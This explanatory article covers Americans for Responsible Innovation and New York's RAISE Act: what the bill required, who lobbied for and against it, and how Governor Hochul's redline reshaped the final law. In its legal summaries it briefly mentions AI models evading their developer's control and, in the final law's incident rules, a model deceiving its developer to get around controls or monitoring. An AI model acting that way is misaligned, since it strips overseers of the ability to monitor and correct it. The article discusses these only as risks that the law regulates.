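# Americans for Responsible Innovation and New York's RAISE Act

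## What is Americans for Responsible Innovation, and what did the RAISE Act propose?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that works on US artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, launched it in March 2024. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating its terms. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

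ARI and the RAISE Act are only loosely connected. ARI spent much of 2025 fighting proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and the RAISE Act was one of the bills at risk. ARI itself is not known to have publicly endorsed the bill.

### Founders and agenda

ARI existed for some months before its launch. In October 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) cited a job listing in which the group said it planned to "become one of the major players influencing AI policy." Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth startup for addiction treatment, said at the time that he was paying for the group entirely himself.

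As Under Secretary of the Army, Carson had concluded that AI would revolutionize warfare. According to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), the arrival of ChatGPT convinced him to build a bipartisan team to advise Congress and federal agencies on civilian AI. The group first argued that government already knew how to regulate dangerous industries and could adapt those tools to AI. It proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, like the one Congress set up for accounting firms, and "know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, to limit who could train models on American cloud computers. It also wanted databases of AI incidents, a suppliers' group of democracies modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

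Almost all of this was work for Washington. One of ARI's first hires, Doug Calidas, had been a senior aide to two Democratic senators and took charge of relations with Congress. Later the group also retained an outside firm: Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists two former Senate Commerce Committee staffers as its lobbyists, effective November 19, 2025. (Federal registrations cover only federal lobbying, so the filing is no evidence either way about Albany.)

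The launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), divided the group's work into national security, current harms such as algorithmic bias, and "emerging risks" that might grow as AI improves. Carson has come to think that current harms and emerging risks belong together, though people who work on AI often treat them as rival causes. In Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), he argued that harms such as discrimination and dangers to children weaken public institutions, making them harder to use against misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

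### Money, and what critics make of it

ARI is a 501(c)(4) organization, a tax status that leaves a nonprofit much freer to lobby than an ordinary charity. Its funding has changed since Gastfriend paid for everything. Both founders provided the seed money at the launch, and they said then that individuals funded the group. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* now names three organizations among its donors: Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years, under its program on potential risks from advanced AI.

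Critics have focused on that connection. Open Philanthropy was a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns. Matsakis placed ARI among several new Washington think tanks, most with ties to the movement, and noted that Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. She thought lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside "this bubble." David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, went much further, arguing that public distrust of AI was manufactured, Fortune (2025) reported. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups favoring strict AI rules and traced much of their money to a few effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz.

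The closest ARI comes to a reply is a general statement of policy. It takes no money from for-profit corporations or from sources outside the United States, and it describes itself as "run fully independently of our donors." At the launch, Carson also pointed to the Republicans and libertarians on its board. The ban on corporate money addresses the conflict of interest ARI would have if OpenAI or Google paid its staff, but not Weiss-Blatt's complaint, which is about a shared outlook among donors. Still, a common donor is weak evidence that anyone dictates ARI's positions, and the group has worked on causes that have little to do with catastrophe, such as a federal law against non-consensual deepfakes.

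ARI has sometimes worked with the industry. In July 2024, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, headed the list of nearly 50 signers on a letter to the leaders of two congressional committees. Other signers included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. The signers wanted Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that was developing tests and guidelines for AI. A second letter followed with more than 60 signers. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called authorizing the institute the "single most important AI policy" that lawmakers could pass before the end of the year.

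The coalition was easy to assemble in one respect, because NIST cannot regulate anyone and the letters asked for voluntary standards. The RAISE Act, by contrast, would make safety practices compulsory.

### What the June bill required

The June bill, the version that passed both chambers on June 12, 2025, applied to very few companies, many of which had already promised to write safety plans. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, argued that no law required them to do so, and that a legal duty would remove the temptation to cut corners.

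The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) based its coverage on both the model and the company. It defined a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million worth of computing. That cost included only the final training run, at average US cloud prices on the day it began, so failed experiments and salaries did not count. A "large developer" was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the likely large developers.

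The bill had a separate rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost passed $5 million. MultiState pointed out that labs make the cheaper versions of their flagship models this way, and that OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing the same with ChatGPT. But the bill's duties applied only to large developers. A lab that had already spent the $100 million that made it a large developer would owe the full set of duties for its small models. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling another developer's model would owe none of them, even though the result counted as a frontier model.

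The bill exempted universities for academic research, though the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, noted in its newsletter that their commercial spin-outs were not exempt. A company that bought all the rights to a frontier model also took on the bill's duties. The bill covered any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. MultiState expected the bill to create a de facto national standard.

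Everything else in the bill hung on the idea of "critical harm." This meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, that a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had caused or "materially enabled." The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
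- through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence).

This is narrower than a reader might expect from the headline numbers. If a criminal gang used a model to help run a billion-dollar cyberattack, but people directed the attack throughout, the harm would seem to fit neither route. Where a person's actions came between the model and the harm, as with a terrorist who got help building a weapon, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

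The bill required a large developer to put in place a written "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe the company's protections against critical harm and its cybersecurity, including defenses against sophisticated attackers who might steal or misuse the model. It also had to detail how the company tested for danger, including whether the model could evade its developer's control or help create another, riskier model, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The company would publish the protocol, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Those officials could demand a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The company also had to review the protocol every year and keep records of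 its safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

MultiState called the RAISE Act "primarily a transparency bill," which is fair for most of it. But one sentence also barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." According to MultiState's summary, the developer would decide whether the risk was unreasonable, but the bill itself did not specify who would decide or define "unreasonable." In practice, the company would have decided first, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision in court.

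Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of one, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had happened. An incident was either actual critical harm or one of four events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm: a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of its safety controls, or unauthorized use. The report could be short, with the date, the reason the event qualified, and a plain description.

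Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. The bill covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing, so a first fine would not have been ruinous. The attorney general could also seek a court order to withdraw a model, which might have cost a company far more.

An earlier draft also required annual outside audits of each developer's compliance and protected employee whistleblowers. Amendments removed both provisions before passage. Bores said that New York labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section. ARI's 2024 federal proposals had included both audits and incident reports, so the June bill kept incident reporting but dropped audits. That doesn't show that ARI had any part in drafting the bill.

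### From passage to signature

After both chambers pass a bill in New York, lawmakers by long custom wait to deliver it until the governor asks for it. The state constitution sets no deadline for delivery. Once the bill arrives, the governor has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, or 30 days if the legislature has adjourned. A contentious bill can wait half a year for delivery. For instance, the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, but Hochul did not request it until December 22, and then vetoed it.

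The delay gives the governor and legislature time to bargain. Besides signing or vetoing a bill, a governor can send its sponsors a marked-up version, or redline, and offer to sign the original if the legislature promises to amend it afterwards. The later bill, called a chapter amendment, may fix a date or a typo, or it may remove the law's main provisions. No rule requires lawmakers to keep their promise once the governor has signed, but according to MultiState, no legislature has broken such a deal. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one bill in seven.

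So the June bill was partly a starting point for negotiation. The final law is much closer to California's SB 53, the first US law on frontier AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) has described the two laws as harmonized.

### Why a Washington group would care

ARI set out its interest in state laws in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper dated June 6, a few days before the June bill passed. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House version would have banned enforcement outright, while a Senate version would have put federal broadband money at risk for states that regulated AI. The paper mentions the RAISE Act in one sentence, alongside SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as an example of the frontier AI legislation that both versions would curb. It offers no opinion on the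 RAISE Act's merits. Its case studies are existing laws, including Gounardes's earlier law on addictive social media feeds for children.

Haykel thought federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, was "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies the cost of following many different rules. He objected to the moratorium because it would create a "regulatory vacuum," removing state protections with no federal ones to replace them. Carson took the same position in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, an ARI press release by MacKenzie. He said there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework.

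On that reasoning, a state law like the RAISE Act matters to ARI chiefly because Congress has not acted. ARI could support the bill and still be willing to give it up later for a good enough federal law. But in 2026 it campaigned against the preemption clause of another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* includes the objection that the clause was "extremely broad as written."

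## What did ARI do for the bill in the 2025 session, and what did opponents argue?

There is no known endorsement, testimony, letter or quotation from ARI about the RAISE Act between March 27, 2025, when Gounardes introduced it in the Senate, and June 12, when both chambers passed it. The only known ARI document from those months that mentions the bill is Haykel's white paper, which took no side. Other organizations ran the public campaign, though ARI could have contacted lawmakers privately or posted about the bill on social media.

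ARI, Encode AI and the Tech Oversight Project all signed *Group support for AI whistleblower bill*, a letter in favor of a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Encode AI and the Tech Oversight Project, both advocacy groups, also backed the RAISE Act, but working with them on the federal bill doesn't mean ARI supported the RAISE Act.

### Who campaigned for the bill

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it had supported the bill throughout the session. Accountable Tech, a group with similar aims, and youth activists from around the country had done the same. When the bill passed, Accountable Tech (2025) urged Hochul to sign it immediately, and the group's director, Nicole Gill, said the bill's safety standards were "commonplace in other industries." Adam Billen of Encode said lawmakers had waited to act on social media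 until the harm was done. Billen told IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that by passing the bill, the legislature had acted on AI before the harms arrived.

In November 2025 the Tech Oversight Project listed the bill's supporters as itself, Encode, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The list also omits Accountable Tech, which supported the bill, so ARI's absence is weak evidence that it did not support the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described a wider coalition that also included labor groups, investors and some startups.

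Bores told Transformer that he also gave the leading AI companies an early draft around October 2024 and a second that December, before introducing the bill. He said that some sent detailed comments, but that others, particularly venture capital groups in California, declined to suggest edits and later spent money trying to kill the bill.

### The poll and the votes

Supporters often cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill and 8% opposed it. Shelter (2025) published the result in *NEW POLL* on June 9, three days before the vote. Shelter's firm, Beacon Research, had interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from May 15 to 20. Support was 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among unaffiliated voters. Shelter also reported that 64% of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the bill, while 4% said they would be less likely.

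The article is labeled "sponsored content" but doesn't name a sponsor for itself or the poll. It also omits the wording of the questions, which is a bigger problem. Few voters can have known much about a state bill on frontier models, so their answers probably depended on how the survey described it. Shelter's own description mentions threats to the power grid and automated crime, but no costs. Only 60% thought the bill would make families safer, so at least 24% of the sample supported it without saying it would do that. The interviews also took place before the sponsors last amended the bill. The poll is reasonable evidence that New Yorkers like the idea of safety rules for AI companies, but weaker evidence about this bill.

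The votes in the legislature were nearly as lopsided. The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, breaks them down by party:

| Chamber | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 95–0 | 24–22 | 119–22 |
| Senate | 37–1 | 21–0 | 58–1 |

The only real division was among Assembly Republicans. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) lists two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, among its sponsors.

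Some opponents complained that lawmakers had rushed the bill. Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) dates the final text to June 9 and passage in both chambers to June 12, so members had three days to review that text. But the bill had been public since March, and Zvi argued that it had followed normal procedure.

### Who answers for misuse?

ARI did not publicly answer the opponents either, so the replies come from the sponsors and other supporters. Some of the objections were out of date by June. Eight industry and policy groups and one individual signed R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a May 12 letter to legislative leaders. They objected to annual outside audits and a formula that tied fines to a company's computing budget and headcount, neither of which was in the June bill.

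Even after those amendments, they still objected that developers would be held liable for what other people did with their models, and nearly every other opponent agreed. On June 17, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill. Writing for NetChoice in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued that nobody holds a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds. The same day, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) objected to punishing developers for uses "they can't predict or control."

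Gounardes also used a car comparison, telling City & State in *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* that the people fighting regulation would never drive their own children around without seatbelts and airbags. His comparison is closer to what the bill did. A car maker isn't responsible for a driver's speeding, but it does have to build a car that protects people in a crash. The June bill likewise required precautions, and the attorney general could sue over inadequate ones before anyone had been hurt.

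The bill also directly addressed uses that developers could not predict, through its tests of foreseeability and prevention. The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source AI developers, called these "untested concepts." Courts routinely use foreseeability in negligence cases but have little experience applying it to general-purpose AI models, so the Alliance's concern about uncertainty was reasonable. CCIA also claimed that the bill would take away legal protections developers rely on, but this is harder to judge because its statement did not specify which clause would do so.

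### Vague terms, and Anthropic's criticism

Hedger listed the words that worried NetChoice: "unreasonable risk," "reasonably foreseeable," "reasonable protections" and "appropriately reduce." A company could face millions of dollars in fines, on this view, without knowing beforehand what the law wanted. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* added that leaving "unreasonable risk" undefined handed the decision to the attorney general instead of the legislature. (The same article put the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people; the bill's figure was 100.)

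*Stop the RAISE Act*, by the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, went further and called the definition of "critical harm" vague as well. That definition is a poor example of vagueness, since it has numerical thresholds and specifies two routes to harm. "Unreasonable risk" is a much better one, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a court and the bill gave the court no test to apply. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable," and that many laws have the same problem.

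The most awkward criticism for the sponsors came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a company that generally favors regulation. He wrote on X that the bill was "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions," which made it difficult to know how to comply. He worried that the state might act before a company had a chance to fix a deficient safety plan. He also thought the definition of a "safety incident" was so broad, and the 72-hour reporting deadline so short, that companies might report trivial events and lose sight of serious ones. His third concern was that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies.

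Bores replied that parts of this were misleading. He said the bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He was right about smaller companies, which the bill's definition of a large developer excluded. He didn't dispute Clark's point that the bill gave companies no chance to fix mistakes, but argued that a right to correct violations first would make enforcement by the attorney general "effectively toothless."

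The arguments over reporting incidents are more evenly matched. Bores noted that financial companies already report cyberattacks within 72 hours and that the first report could be short, and Zvi thought two sentences would be enough. The bill also counted an event as an incident only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm," which should have ruled out most trivial cases. But one of the listed events was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user." Software agents that work for hours without supervision may do that often. Each time, the company would have had three days to decide whether the behavior showed an increased risk of critical harm, and a cautious lawyer might well have told it to report.

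Hedger had compared the bill to European regulation, which he also considered both exacting and vague. In August the sponsors used the same comparison to defend the bill. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had just agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for AI. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible*, said this showed that the claim that developers couldn't follow such rules "was always a lie." The agreement is good evidence that large companies can write safety plans and keep to them, but it doesn't settle how a New York court would have interpreted "unreasonable."

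### Open models

The AI Alliance told legislative leaders on June 10 that the bill would be "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. Anyone can download an open model's weights and modify the model, and its developer cannot see or stop what they do with it, so the Alliance thought developers could not meet a duty to guard against malicious use. It expected developers to forbid New York companies from using their open models. Those companies would then have to pay for something they could have had for free, or use older technology.

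The bill's text partly supported this objection. It had no exemption for open models, and the New York State Senate's definition of "deploy" included making a model available for "modification" or "copying." A developer can withdraw a hosted model if it proves dangerous, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer of an open model would therefore have to be confident about the risk before release.

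"Ban" is still too strong a word, because the bill prohibited a release only if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the state would have had to prove. Zvi pointed out that a company could publish a protocol saying it planned to release its weights without running any tests, though it might then face public criticism or a lawsuit. The bill also covered very few models at the time. Based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, Zvi thought xAI's Grok 3, which was not open, was probably the only existing model above the computing threshold. The Alliance's argument was about future open models, and it becomes more serious as those models become more capable.

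### Startups

Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups." Zvi replied that not one of the 9,000 would have to do anything. (The Chamber had also signed the May letter, which put the number of AI startups in the state at "more than 2,000.")

Zvi was right about direct obligations, for the same reason that Bores was right about Clark's smaller companies. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* predicted that "every startup will eventually be covered" as training became more efficient. But efficiency would tend to have the opposite effect. Except for distilled models, the bill set a minimum cost as well as a minimum amount of computing. As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size costs less to train and can fall below the dollar threshold. One commenter on Zvi's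 article saw this as a loophole that would grow over time. The AI Alliance also cited efficiency, but argued that the amount of computing was a bad measure of danger, since small models were already competing with the largest ones. This criticism is stronger, though it suggests that the bill would cover too few models.

The Network also pointed to the bill's rule on distilled models, but that rule put no duties on a startup that wasn't already a large developer. Indirect harm is more plausible, because startups that build on free models would suffer if the large developers stopped releasing them.

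When City & State asked the sponsors about the Network's memo, neither addressed its arguments about startups. Bores criticized Andreessen Horowitz over a controversial hire, and Gounardes said the industry's biggest voices had bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign. Bores later made a fuller case in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He compared the bill with existing cybersecurity rules, which require companies to run security programs and report breaches, and observed that Wall Street "did not relocate to Delaware."

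### Models or uses

Other critics accepted the goal but thought the state was regulating the wrong thing. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argued that trying to ensure safety at the level of the model could turn "a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden." Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, preferred rules for particular uses. According to WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI*, its president, Julie Samuels, didn't oppose state regulation itself, and the group gave health care decisions as an example of a use a state might regulate.

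Regulating how AI is used works well when the user is a hospital or an insurer, but less well for the harms in the June bill. Someone building a biological weapon is already breaking the law and won't be deterred by a rule about using AI, and a model acting on its own has no user to regulate. In both cases, the developer is the only party that could have taken precautions and that the state can find. Bores described the bill as a "basic floor of safety" for companies under strong pressure to take shortcuts.

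The signers of the May letter also asked why, if these models were so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's own research consortium. The question is fair, because a model's risk doesn't depend on who trained it. The June bill limited its exemption to universities doing academic research, but the sponsors do not seem to have explained why that research would be safer.

### Free speech and the "patchwork"

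NetChoice's last objection was that the bill breached the First Amendment by compelling companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm. Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that California compelled speech by requiring businesses to give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. New York is in a different circuit, so the ruling would not have bound federal courts there. A court might also distinguish the effects of a website's design from a company's precautions against a chemical weapon. But the bill did require companies to publish judgments about risk, and a First Amendment challenge would have been serious.

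Hedger also warned of a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws. Bores partly agreed. "The best version of this is one that happens at the federal level," he told Transformer, but "the optimal version is one that exists." This was the only objection on which ARI had published a view. Haykel took a position close to Bores's in a paper that was not about New York.

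## What happened during the governor's review, and what did the final law keep?

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, more than six months after the June 12 vote. During that time, industry groups pressed her to veto it or bring it closer to California's SB 53. In December she proposed replacing the whole text with California's, and the sponsors then bargained for changes. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

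During this period, ARI is not known to have written to Hochul, advertised about the bill, commented to the press, or reacted publicly to the redline or the signing. It may have done something less visible. A private letter would probably be in the bill jacket, the state's file on a signed bill, and paid lobbying should appear in New York's disclosure filings.

Other supporters kept campaigning publicly. On December 12, a group of New York parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. The June bill would have done little about such harms, since its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the parents saw the lobbying against it as a test of whether AI companies would accept any safety rules.

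### Lobbying, advertising and fundraisers

The American Innovators Network, the coalition that includes Andreessen Horowitz, ran the best-documented campaign against the bill. City & State (2025) reported in June that the network planned to spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. By October, Transformer had found state records of lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One, with the firm J Strategies, included "grassroots mobilization" through social media and petitions.

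The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising since the start of June. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Its Facebook ads, some of which included a form letter for viewers to send to the governor, cost between $57,000 and almost $70,000 and appeared about two million times. Part of this money went toward fighting other AI bills in New York.

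The AI Alliance joined in late. According to The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, it spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on ads that began on November 23 and may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance warned in the ads that the bill would slow down an industry "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs." Its members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, but that doesn't mean the universities approved the ads. Gounardes later complained to the San Francisco Public Press that well-financed groups had used ads and text messages to claim the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate."

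The large AI companies' spending is harder to determine. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that a handful of them had increased their spending on AI advocacy in the state since 2023, and that Anthropic had registered to lobby there for the first time in July 2025. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), cited "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" against the bill. Reporters have tied sums in the hundreds of thousands of dollars to New York's AI bills, though the "millions" may be true of the companies' lobbying as a whole.

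No comparable advertising total is known for the bill's supporters, but Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, according to Issie Lapowsky, a freelance journalist who covered Hochul's rewrite of the bill for Transformer in December 2025. David Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported, without giving amounts, that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had also held fundraisers for her. Some of his sources suspected that she had delayed her decision for so long to raise money from both sides.

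Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions." Both sides raised money for Hochul, so the fundraisers are poor evidence of why she mostly chose one side's version. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought the super PAC attacking Bores had scared Hochul, but called this a "gut reaction." SB 53 may also have been a convenient model, since Newsom had signed it in September and much of the industry was already asking New York to copy it.

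### The December redline

On December 9, Hochul sent the sponsors a redline that crossed out the entire bill. Lapowsky's sources said the new text was SB 53 with minimal changes, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also cites people who called it a nearly verbatim copy.

The biggest change was in which companies had the main duties. The June bill assigned them based on a company's spending on computing, while the redline, like SB 53, assigned them based on whether it earned more than $500 million a year. Hochul also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the redline, a developer would have had to publish its safety tests but could have released a model that failed them. The redline also replaced the June bill's protocol, which had to "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm," with a "framework," which Dayen described as an account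 of the company's general approach.

Companies would have had 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, unless someone's life was in imminent danger, and the maximum fine would have fallen to $1 million. The governor's office also dropped the rule on distilled models, which the sponsors had aimed partly at Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the office had "just let China off the hook."

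Another source said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become a ceiling. The redline went further than some in the industry had wanted. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the June bill's wording to California's, but none of that wording survived. The sources took the message to be "take it or leave it."

### What the sponsors won back

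The talks first reached a stalemate, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The two sides had a deal by December 19, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, which would start once a company had good reason to believe an incident had happened. They also changed the wording so that a company's framework would have to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" a risk, whereas the redline had let it describe how the company "approaches" one. The maximum fine for repeat violations rose to $3 million, and the state would set up a new office to oversee the law.

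| | June bill | Redline | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute, with at least one frontier model | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million |
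| New state office | No | None reported | Yes |

The June bill and the final law set the same deadline for incident reports, but the final law defines an incident much more narrowly. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to the New York State Senate's text, the final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model.

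Under the final law, developers must report only one kind of incident that need not involve injury or damage. It occurs when a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke the behavior. So Lapowsky's summary of the redline, that companies would report only after harm had occurred, is nearly true of the final law too.

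In place of the release ban, the final law requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. If a company promised not to release any model that could give expert help with a biological weapon, and then released one, it would be breaking the law. A company whose framework allowed more risk would have more freedom to release its models. The June bill set a standard that applied regardless of what a company had promised, and it let the attorney general seek a court order as well as a fine. The final law's section on violations provides only for fines.

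The final law is broader than the June bill in some respects. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, instead of 100, and includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This matters because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

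The new office, within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. This is probably the sponsors' most valuable gain, because the office can respond to new risks without waiting for another bill. But its power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, so it could hardly restore the release ban by itself.

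### A developer with little revenue

An example shows how coverage changed. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year and has spent $150 million on computing for one model's final training run, which used more than 10^26 operations. The model meets both of the June bill's tests for a frontier model, and the company's total spending exceeds the $100 million threshold for a large developer. The company would have had to meet every duty in the June bill, including the duty not to release the model if the risk was unreasonable.

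(If the company had divided the same $150 million equally between two models, neither would have cost more than $100 million, and the June bill would not have applied at all.)

Under the final law, the company is a "frontier developer" but not a "large frontier developer," because its revenue is below $500 million. It has no duty to write a safety framework, send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments, or register. It still has three main duties:

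- to publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving such facts as its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use;
- to make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; and
- to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

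However, the law allows civil penalties only against a "large frontier developer," according to the codified penalty section in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. A smaller company must report a fatal loss of control within three days, but the attorney general couldn't fine it under this law for failing to do so.

Transformer gave Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as a likely example of such a company, since it has no revenue and is thought to be training large models. Low revenue doesn't make a company's model less dangerous, and a well-funded startup can afford a safety plan. On the other hand, the final law has no minimum training cost. The June bill would not have covered a company with $600 million in revenue that trained a frontier model for $80 million, but the final law applies all its main duties to that company.

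### Gutting or harmonization?

Dayen called the redline a "gutting" of the bill, and one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the redlined version and vetoing the bill. The largest developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, so a New York copy of that law would mainly have let a second attorney general punish the same conduct. After the bargaining, Gounardes told City & State that lawmakers had passed "the strongest law in the country," but the country had only one other frontier AI law.

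The argument for copying California is that developers can use the same definitions and safety framework in both states. The Carnegie Endowment presented the law as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws, and Hochul called the two laws a "unified benchmark" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025), although Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticized the June bill.

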